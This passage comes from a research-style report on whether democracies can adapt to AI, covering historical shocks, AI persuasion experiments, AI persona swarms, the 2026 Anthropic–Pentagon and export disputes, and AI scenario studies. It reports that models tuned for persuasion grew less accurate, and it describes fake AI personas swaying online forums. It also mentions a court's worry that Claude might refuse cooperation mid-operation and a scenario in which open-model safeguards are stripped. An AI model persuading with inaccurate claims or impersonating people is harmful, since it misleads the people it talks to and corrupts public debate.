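2. From the summer of 1830, labourers across much of the countryside destroyed machines, burned hay and barns, and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more riots where farmers had adopted more machines. They used differences in soil, which affected how useful the machines were, to show that the machines helped to cause the riots. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poor.
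3. The authorities put down the riots harshly, but the violence frightened people who had the vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. In the 1831 election, constituencies with more riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform.
4. The new House of Commons passed a reform bill, the House of Lords rejected it, and further protests followed. The Lords gave way in 1832. The Reform Act abolished many tiny constituencies and extended the vote to more of the middle class.

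These events show that people without votes or much money could still influence those who had both, and that a partly representative parliament could change its own rules within two years of a technological shock. But the labourers gained very little. They still could not vote, they were not compensated for their losses, and in 1834 the reformed Parliament made poor relief harsher.

Britain was not yet a democracy, so the case cannot show that democracies adapt better. It also cannot show that the machines caused the Reform Act, because the campaign for reform was decades old and a revolution in France in July 1830 had also alarmed the ruling class. Aidt and Franck's comparison shows that riots changed votes in particular places, but not that reform would have failed without them. A government with modern surveillance might have stopped the riots before they frightened anyone.

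### What Covid-19 showed about trust

The pandemic gave every government a similar test at almost the same time. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for differences such as population age. They found no clear link between a country's level of democracy and its infection or death rates. Government effectiveness did not predict these rates well either. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and, above all, one another.

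Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world would have had 13% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, and 40% fewer if people everywhere trusted each other at least as much as Danes do. These estimates hold only if trust itself reduces infections. Trust could instead be a sign of something else that does, such as low inequality or a history of honest government. People in autocracies may also be afraid to say in a survey that they distrust their rulers.

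The records of individual countries also don't show clearly whether democracy helped or hurt. China's government stopped the first wave with measures that few democracies would have accepted. But local officials had punished doctors who gave early warnings, and the government kept its strict controls until protests broke out in late 2022, after the period that Bollyky and colleagues studied. The government acted quickly but was bad at noticing harm and correcting mistakes. Britain and the United States acted late even though their free press had published many warnings from Italy. Taiwan and New Zealand, also democracies, acted early.

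### Democracy, state capacity and trust

Democracy, state capacity and trust help with different parts of adaptation. Democracy gives people who have lost income a way to demand help. State capacity allows the government to find those people and pay them. Trust makes them more likely to apply for help and makes everyone else more willing to pay the taxes that fund it.

Suppose AI puts a million people out of work. In a democracy with a weak administration, the law entitles 80% of them to compensation, 90% of those entitled apply, and the government pays half of the applicants. Compensation therefore reaches 36% of the unemployed (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5). In an efficient autocracy, the law entitles only 40%, 90% of those entitled again apply, and the government pays 95% of applicants. Compensation reaches 34%, so the democracy has almost no advantage. If the democracy could pay 90% of applicants,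 compensation would reach 65%.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that several countries they count as democracies in 2010, including Bangladesh and Nepal, still struggled with corruption and a lack of state capacity. A country can also be well governed without being democratic, as South Korea was in 1980. Comparisons that use only a democracy score therefore group well-governed countries with poorly governed ones. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a better way to measure a society's resilience to advanced AI. Researchers would first define the outcome they want to study, then identify the capacities that should produce it, and then choose indicators for each capacity. The framework is a plan for measurement, so it does not yet show which capacities matter most.

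The three can also reinforce or weaken one another. Governments that answer to voters may earn more trust over time, in which case Bollyky and colleagues' results understate the value of democracy. But the workers exposed to robots became less satisfied with both government and democracy, so a badly handled shock can reduce the trust a country needs to handle the next one.

An autocracy with high state capacity may handle a well-understood problem as well as a democracy does. But its rulers can choose not to compensate people who lose out, and they may not hear that a policy is failing. Democracy is therefore likely to help most when nobody knows the right policy in advance, which is probably the case with AI.

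### Can institutions adapt in years instead of decades?

Most of the evidence for the resilience claim comes from slow processes. The economic benefits that Acemoglu and colleagues found took 25 years to build up, and Rodrik measured growth over 14 years. In the districts that Autor and colleagues studied, the Republican gains in Congress appeared only in 2010, when the surge in Chinese imports was nearly over. If AI changed the economy in five years, voters might elect a government to deal with the problem only after most of the job losses had happened.

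Suppose a legislature takes five years to recognise a new kind of job loss, pass a compensation scheme and start paying. If AI eliminates one job in every hundred each year, 5% of workers lose their jobs before any help arrives, and if it eliminates five, 25% do. Bernardi and colleagues warn that major labour market disruption could make society so unstable that the problem becomes harder to solve.

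Democracies can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020, Britain's government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers left idle by the pandemic, and employers could claim the money a month later. But nearly everyone could see the cause of the problem, and most expected it to be temporary. AI's effects are harder to trace. A company that hires fewer graduates may not say whether AI is the reason, and voters who still have jobs may doubt that those without jobs need help.

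Governments could save time by deciding in advance what they will do. Unemployment insurance already works this way, because spending rises with the number of claims without a new law. Ovadya and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which an authority commits to starting a binding democratic process automatically when a specified condition occurs. A parliament could, for example, require a citizens' assembly on AI and work if employment fell by three percentage points in a year. Developers could also release powerful systems in stages, which Bernardi and colleagues recommend to give society more time.

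Automatic compensation would still need funding. If 5% of workers lost their jobs and received half their old wages, a tax of about 2.6% on everyone else's wages would cover the cost, assuming equal pay. If 25% lost their jobs, the tax would have to be about 17%, and the people paying it might worry about their own jobs. Taxing AI profits instead would spare them, but few voters would see a need for such a tax before the layoffs began.

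## How are democratic institutions coping with AI so far?

In an exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, two thirds of American voters said that AI would harm society more than it would help, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. To act on such worries, a democracy needs a public debate in which people can form their own views and a government that can make AI companies do things they don't want to do. The evidence about public debate comes mainly from experiments, and the evidence about governments comes mainly from a handful of American disputes in 2026.

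### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 language models could change the political views of 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with a model that had been told which position to argue for, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Models with a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points. An instruction to provide facts and evidence increased the effect to 10.6 points.

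These experiments also suggest that a group with little money could have a very persuasive model. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, and tuning a model for persuasion could add more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose a small open-weight model's replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, about the same as one version of the far larger GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

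*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The persuaders included world debating champions, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

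| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters coached with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

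Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. This weakens the claim that democracies are resilient, because they are supposed to correct their mistakes through open debate. A free press can still expose a false claim, but it may do so after the claim has spread through thousands of private conversations.

### From experiments to elections

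When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

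A political campaign would also struggle to get voters to talk to its chatbot. If 5% of the electorate had a conversation like those in the experiments, average agreement with the campaign's position would rise by about 0.65 points on the day of the conversation (5% × 13) and by only 0.1 points several months later. These figures could still overstate the effect on the election result, since people can change their minds about a policy without changing their vote.

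A company whose chatbot most voters already use would have a ready audience. If every voter had such a conversation, the lasting effect would be 1.9 points instead of 0.1, and repeated conversations might add to it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models. Small open-weight models can be as persuasive as large ones, but they don't have the reach of a popular assistant.

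Evidence from real elections is much weaker. *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia* (*Journal of Democracy en Español*, 2026) describes many uses of AI in recent campaigns. Chatbots impersonated politicians, fake newspapers filled social media with generated articles, and synthetic videos showed dead national leaders endorsing candidates. People also used AI to make sexual images of female candidates without their consent. Even so, it was hard to tell in January 2025 whether these uses had made much difference. An election has no control group, and a candidate who used AI may have won because of the economy.

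The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) argues that AI helps good and bad actors alike to pursue the goals they already had. For example, a foreign intelligence service can use it to write propaganda in a language its staff do not speak, and a challenger with little money can use it to produce advertisements and answer voters' questions. When opposing sides both use AI, its effects on election results may partly cancel out, though voters could still end up less well informed.

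### Coordinated AI personas

AI could also influence people by making an opinion look more popular than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns about groups of AI agents that imitate how people behave in online communities. For example, in a forum with 200 real members, 120 might oppose a proposal and 80 support it. If somebody adds 100 convincing fake members who support it, the apparent majority changes from 60% against to 60% in favour. Real members may then change their minds or stop arguing, even if none of the fake members makes a good argument.

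Older networks of automated accounts are easier to detect than AI swarms because they tend to post the same messages. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on risks in Africa, uses "swarm" only for AI agents that have lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to the reactions they get and pursue a common aim with some independence. A team of people who use AI to write posts for fifty fake accounts would not qualify. The parts of such a swarm already exist, but nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

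The *Science* article is an argument about what AI makes possible and does not measure harm. The argument is plausible because running fake accounts used to take a lot of labour, which AI greatly reduces. Platforms could respond by requiring proof of identity, but this would also expose people with good reasons to post anonymously, such as dissidents and whistleblowers.

### Can AI help people agree?

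The same ability to produce text quickly can help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants in Britain. It worked in four steps:

1. Each member of a small group wrote down an opinion on a political question.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept.
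3. Another model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picked a winner by a voting rule.
4. Members criticised the winning statement, and the AI revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also moved closer together. Results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

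The preference for AI was fairly modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. Group members never spoke to one another, so the experiment could not show whether AI would preserve the trust that people build by talking face to face. The system did not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement. The most important open question is whether AI mediation helps when people have something to lose, since participants in a study can accept a compromise on taxes without having to pay them.

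Later projects have tried AI in real local politics. In early 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, invited residents to suggest and vote on ideas for the city's future. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and Google's Jigsaw unit used AI to sort and summarise the ideas. Officials could hardly have read and compared so many contributions in a few weeks without help. But the participants were volunteers, who may have differed from other residents, and the city was free to ignore the results.

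### More referendums, less deliberation?

In some countries, citizens can force a public vote by collecting enough signatures. The political scientist David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that AI will make such votes cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft laws, organise supporters and tailor appeals to individual voters. He worries that this will weaken the conditions that make the votes legitimate. The Journal of Democracy's *AI's Democracy Dilemma* quotes his warning of a system "more plebiscitary than deliberative", in which people vote often but rarely think a question through together.

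Suppose a conscientious voter spends ten hours a year studying ballot proposals. If the number of proposals rises from four to forty, the time for each falls from two and a half hours to fifteen minutes. AI could summarise the proposals, but the voter would depend on the summaries, and campaigns would use AI too.

As a side effect, signature requirements have also helped groups learn who objected to their proposals and why, because recruiting thousands of volunteers usually meant negotiating with unions, churches or local associations. A group that can qualify a proposal with AI may skip these negotiations. Governments could respond by requiring more signatures or a period of public deliberation before each vote. Altman's argument is a forecast, and nobody has yet measured whether AI has this effect.

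### Five attempts to restrain AI companies

Even a well-informed public needs institutions that can act on its wishes. In 2026, governments used or gained several ways to restrain AI companies, some much more open to review from outside the executive than others.

| Measure | Who restrains whom | Authority | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | US Department of War restrains Anthropic | Two laws on procurement | Courts struck down one designation and upheld the other |
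| Export order | US Commerce Department restrains Anthropic | Export-control law | Courts have a limited role, but Congress can change the law |
| White House accord | Six companies restrain themselves | Voluntary promises | None with legal force |
| EU AI Act | European Commission restrains developers | European legislation | EU courts |
| Illinois audit law | A state restrains developers | State legislation | Courts, and Congress could override it |

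### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, was about who decides how the armed forces may use AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

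On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This allowed the government to stop its contractors and their suppliers from using Anthropic's products (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the decision in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding one supply chain risk designation invalid and calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. She permanently blocked the designation. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, points out that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government may not, however, punish Anthropic by telling contractors to end unrelated business with it.

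On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic, upholding the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. It did not require any hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought the law did.

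The two courts also disagreed about the government's motives. The California judge saw the government's actions as punishment for public criticism. The Washington majority concluded from the same facts that Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that the department had skipped procedures legally required before an exclusion, but treated this as a harmless error.

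On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

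The courts checked the executive in this case, but slowly and only in part. Nearly six months passed between the designation and the California ruling, and a company with less money than Anthropic might have given in before then. The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

### The June export order

The export order that led Anthropic to switch off its two best models worked much faster. The Commerce Department issued it on 12 June 2026, citing national security. Two weeks later, it let Anthropic supply one of the models, Mythos 5, to some "trusted" American organisations. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, the department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. The dispute lasted 18 days, less time than a court would normally take to reach a decision.

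In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licensing requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

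The order shows that a government can still stop a leading developer overnight, which supports nonplus's view that states would block most takeovers by company leaders. It is less reassuring about democracy, because Congress did not vote on the order and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's decisions from much of the court review that other agencies face. Export law suits weapons and chips, which cross borders one shipment at a time. Customers reach an AI model over the internet, so applying export law to it gave a few officials control over who could use the model, even within the United States.

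The government also influenced companies that had received no order. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers."

### Promises and laws

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding.

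At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

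The accord could still be useful because its dates and named tasks make it easier to see who has broken a promise. But the companies choose and pay their own auditors and have a large say in the standards. An auditor who found a serious problem could report it to the board, but the accord gives no court the power to make the board act. The president could also overlook a breach by a company he liked.

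Illinois has passed a law on AI audits rather than rely on companies' promises. Companies can challenge the law in court, and the state legislature can amend it if it works badly. But Congress could override it with a weaker federal law.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The elected European Parliament and the member governments passed the law, and the EU's courts can cancel or reduce a fine.

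These powers are too new to have much of a record. Their effect will depend on Europe's bargaining position, since most leading developers are American or Chinese. A developer could keep a model out of Europe, or ask its own government to retaliate with tariffs. Because Europe's market is large, the Commission has considerable leverage over products that companies want to sell there, but it has hardly any over a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

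### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who gets elected to regulate them. Much of their election spending goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated AI-related spending in the midterms. Leading the Future, whose funders include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports light federal regulation. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, supports stricter rules.

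NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its money, so its higher win rate does not show that its spending was more effective.

The industry did badly in contested races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. This count presumably covers only a small set of general-election races, since it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the 41 wins. Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. But Democrats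 did well across the country, so the defeat may have had little to do with AI.

Money may matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his figures, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. His defeat doesn't prove that the industry can remove a troublesome legislator, because the side supporting him spent more. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him.

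A campaign like the one against Bores could still influence legislators elsewhere. If 100 state legislators were considering AI bills and ten dropped theirs for fear of a well-funded opponent, the industry would have prevented ten bills by paying for one race, and no election result would reveal it. Voters may also struggle to see who is paying. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke federal disclosure rules.

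Elon Musk, who controls the frontier developer xAI through SpaceX, spent more than $445 million on the election, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about half of that money supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Several Democrats in the new Congress have promised to investigate technology companies. The midterms therefore suggest that voters can still defeat candidates backed by a great deal of AI money, at least when they dislike its source and the opposing party is popular.

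Lobbying happens between elections and attracts less attention. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. That is tiny compared with the sums spent on the midterms, but a lobbyist needs to persuade only a few officials about the wording of a rule, not hundreds of thousands of voters. Disclosure forms also leave out much of a company's influence, such as the advice its engineers give to officials who know less about AI.

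### When discipline becomes capture

A state that can discipline AI companies may also be able to make them serve the people in power. The terms that Anthropic defended were a small check on the government because they stopped it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The government used a power over suppliers to punish the company for keeping that check, so not every action against an AI company should count as a success for democracy.

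The government has a reasonable argument. Voters elected the president, not Anthropic's directors, and a democracy can hardly let a company decide which lawful operations its army may carry out. But the phrase "any lawful use" protects citizens only as well as the law does. If the law does not yet cover what AI makes possible, or if the government decides for itself what is lawful, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles left.

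A company's refusal is a weak obstacle when the government has other suppliers. Suppose five companies could each provide a surveillance system, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is about 33% (0.8⁵), so the government will probably find a willing supplier. If the threat of exclusion reduces each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all five refuse falls to 3%. Although competition between developers makes it harder for any one of them to dominate the government, it also helps the government get what it wants from one of them.

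Government discipline of AI companies is less likely to become capture if the same published rule applies to every company and an independent body can overturn the decision. The EU's powers meet both conditions on paper, but the export order met neither very well. It named one company, and the threat of new controls gave that company a lasting reason to keep officials happy. Such a relationship could develop into the kind of alliance between a head of government and an AI company that makes a takeover easier, even if neither side planned it.

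The decision of the full appeals court in Washington therefore matters to companies other than Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the September ruling could let the government use a law usually associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions hinder it. If the ruling stands, an American developer that refuses to let the government use its AI for surveillance will risk losing both its military contracts and its business with other companies that need Pentagon work.

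## How have existing scenario studies treated the two drivers?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon depended heavily on whether courts could restrain the executive. Two detailed scenario studies for policymakers, one from the British government and one from a Brussels think tank, vary the concentration of AI in several ways but not the strength of a country's courts, legislature or elections, and neither study gives probabilities. An online book includes democracy and assigns probabilities to it, but its results contradict one another.

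### The British government's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five ways AI could develop by 2030 and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. One of these, "distribution and model access", covers concentration, where 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise the best AI and 5 means that many compete. The table leaves out the sixth uncertainty, how widely people adopt AI.

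| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so comparing these two scenarios best shows what concentration might do. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead, open-weight models have partly caught up, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, unemployment in Britain reaches recession levels, and most of the profits go abroad. But the scenarios also differ in how much countries cooperate and how readily firms replace workers, so concentration may not cause all of the harm.

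Wide distribution of AI power also has drawbacks. In Open Frontier, criminals and hostile states use open-weight models to attack faster than defenders can respond. The two scenarios with a middle distribution score have the best cooperation and are among the most secure. This fits the earlier suggestion that harm may be greatest at both extremes of concentration, but is not evidence for it, because the combinations of scores were chosen for the study.

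The distribution score also merges several kinds of concentration. In Take-Off, the leading American companies join a single partnership with the government, which keeps the best systems for itself at first. Take-Off scores 2, while Transformation Economy, in which two companies sell to everyone, scores 1. Take-Off seems more dangerous if the concern is political power.

The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. The scenarios do include democratic politics. In Slow Burn, hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters in conversation before elections, and in Transformation Economy, populist parties campaign against AI. But none compares how the same shock would affect countries with stronger and weaker institutions, so the scenarios cannot be used to test the resilience claim. The Office also declines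 to estimate how likely each scenario is, although it expects frontier AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030.

### Ten endings from a Brussels think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, part of the Advanced AI: Possible Futures project, presents five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether development is centralised or decentralised. The researchers started with nine yes-or-no parameters, which allow 512 combinations. They discarded the combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results using comments from 20 experts.

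Three parameters concern concentration: whether one developer leads by at least a year, whether the American lead over China is less than a year, and whether anyone can download very large models. The parameter closest to an institution is a binding safety agreement between at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. The Centre for Future Generations also considered public backlash and job losses as parameters, but treated backlash as a cause of other parameters and job losses as a consequence.

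Two endings show that a democracy might need an alternative supplier when a few foreign companies dominate AI. Both begin with five leading American firms. In "The agent economy", a European company trains a competitive model on European hardware. The EU can then resist American lobbying, and only one of the five firms leaves. In "Silicon blackmail", Europe has no good alternative. Two firms suspend their European operations, and the other three hint that they might leave as well. The European Commission still refuses to weaken its rules, and the firms begin to pause their services. The EU resists pressure in both endings, but it can withstand the loss of American services only when it has another supplier.

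Concentration turns out better in "Licensed utopia", where an international agency inspects a few licensed companies and treaty countries share the proceeds of a 25% AI tax. Many people still worry about the companies' power. This ending resembles the top left of the earlier table (high concentration and strong institutions), except that the institutions are international.

The scenario "Decentralised mayhem" is the main warning about dispersed AI power. In it, a group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, and automated attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments. The researchers thought it plausible that powerful open-weight models would not lead to large-scale misuse, but they left out such futures because they considered them less useful for policy. The scenario is therefore not evidence that open models usually cause mayhem.

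The parameter values printed beside that rule describe open models with poor safeguards, the opposite of what the researchers say they left out. The error probably had little effect here because people wrote and reviewed the stories. In a model that calculates its results automatically, a similar error could change the main finding.

The Centre for Future Generations decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted policymakers to think about the decisions that lead to each future. That is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means readers cannot use the study to judge whether concentrated AI power or weak institutions matter more.

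### How climate researchers include institutions

Climate researchers have built institutions into their scenarios for about a decade. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which the Centre for Future Generations names as one of its models, are five stories about how societies might develop this century, with projections of population, education and income. Researchers can combine each pathway with different amounts of warming to compare how the same climate would affect societies that differ in their ability to cope.

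*The roads ahead* (Brian O'Neill and colleagues, 2017) tells the story of each pathway and describes its institutions. In the "sustainability" pathway, institutions work well nationally and internationally. In "regional rivalry", global institutions are weak and national governments dominate. In "inequality", institutions serve a political and business elite but not the rest of society. The last two roughly correspond to the fragmented and dystopian outcomes, though both pathways are milder.

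In *Governance in socioeconomic pathways and its role for future adaptive capacity* (2020), Marina Andrijevic and colleagues projected the quality of government in each country and used the projections to estimate how well countries could adapt to climate change. In the regional rivalry pathway, 30% of the world's people still live under weak governance in 2050, while in the sustainability pathway almost nobody does.

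This comes much closer to testing the resilience claim than either AI study does. But the projections rely on the past relationship between good government and factors such as income and education. If AI made countries rich without making their governments depend on educated citizens, that relationship might no longer hold.

### A society of 34 groups

A model can also treat institutions as participants that react to events. *Cognitive Scaffolds for a Human Future* (Pabo, 2025) divides society into 34 groups, or "agents", including technology companies, regulators, investors, parents and AI systems. The user considers how AI would affect each group and what the group would probably do, then looks for patterns in how the groups affect one another.

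Agent-based models are normally computer programs in which many simulated individuals follow explicit rules. Pabo's version is a structured way of thinking, and he does not claim it is a formal mathematical model. With 34 groups, there are 1,122 ways for one group to affect another directly (34 × 33), so two careful users could easily reach different conclusions. He encourages users to change the groups and compare results.

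Pabo is pessimistic about both drivers. He expects AI to widen inequality, increase the power of large technology companies and change society faster than American democracy can adjust. He also suggests that authoritarian governments may stay more stable, because they can use AI to control their populations and can act decisively against technology companies. This directly challenges the resilience claim, but it depends on his assumption that nearly everyone will use AI selfishly. He also gives little weight to the problems autocrats face, such as officials who hide bad news.

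### A simulation of 64 futures

*AI Futures* (2024), an online book, combines both drivers in a model with causal links and probabilities. The author, institution and code link fields contain placeholder text, so nobody can identify who is responsible for the results or rerun the code. Its probabilities are worthless as forecasts, but the book is a useful example because it contains enough detail about its method to show how such a model can go wrong.

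The book's six yes-or-no questions about the world up to 2050 produce 64 combinations, each written as six letters. AAAAAA means that every answer is in the A column.

| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI progress | Accelerates, 91.1% | Meets barriers, 8.9% |
| 2. General intelligence | Achieved, 44.3% | Not achieved, 55.7% |
| 3. Effect on workers | Complements them, 25.1% | Displaces them, 74.9% |
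| 4. Safety | Under control, 59.7% | Serious risks, 40.3% |
| 5. Development | Distributed, 22.1% | Centralised, 77.9% |
| 6. Government | Democratic, 36.1% | Authoritarian, 63.9% |

It then groups the combinations into three futures: adaptive integration (42%), fragmented disruption (31%) and constrained evolution (27%).

The sixth question is badly defined. The world already has roughly as many autocracies as democracies, so a single global answer gives little information about whether any particular democracy survives.

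### From evidence to probabilities

The probabilities in the table come from 120 pieces of evidence. Every question starts at 50%, and each piece of evidence moves the answer in three steps:

1. The piece gets a quality score from 0 to 1, based on its authority, method, date and replication.
2. The model subtracts 0.5 from the score and multiplies the result by the piece's relevance.
3. It adds this number to the log-odds of the answer that the piece supports. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

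Evidence for centralised development has an average quality of 0.787, so a fully relevant piece adds 0.287. Having four or five more such pieces on that side than on the other raises the probability from 50% to about 78%, and another five would raise it to about 94%. The result therefore depends largely on how many sources the researchers happened to collect.

*AI Futures* describes this method as Bayesian, but Bayes' rule uses the strength of evidence rather than its quality. Evidence is strong if it would be much more likely under one answer than under the other. An excellent study of data-centre costs should not change the probability if its findings are equally compatible with centralised and distributed development. The method also treats every source as independent, so it counts the same estimate five times if five reports repeat it.

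The book also breaks its own rule of accepting only work published since 2020. Its evidence on jobs includes a 2013 Oxford estimate that 47% of jobs could be automated, which covers only the United States.

### Links that run one way

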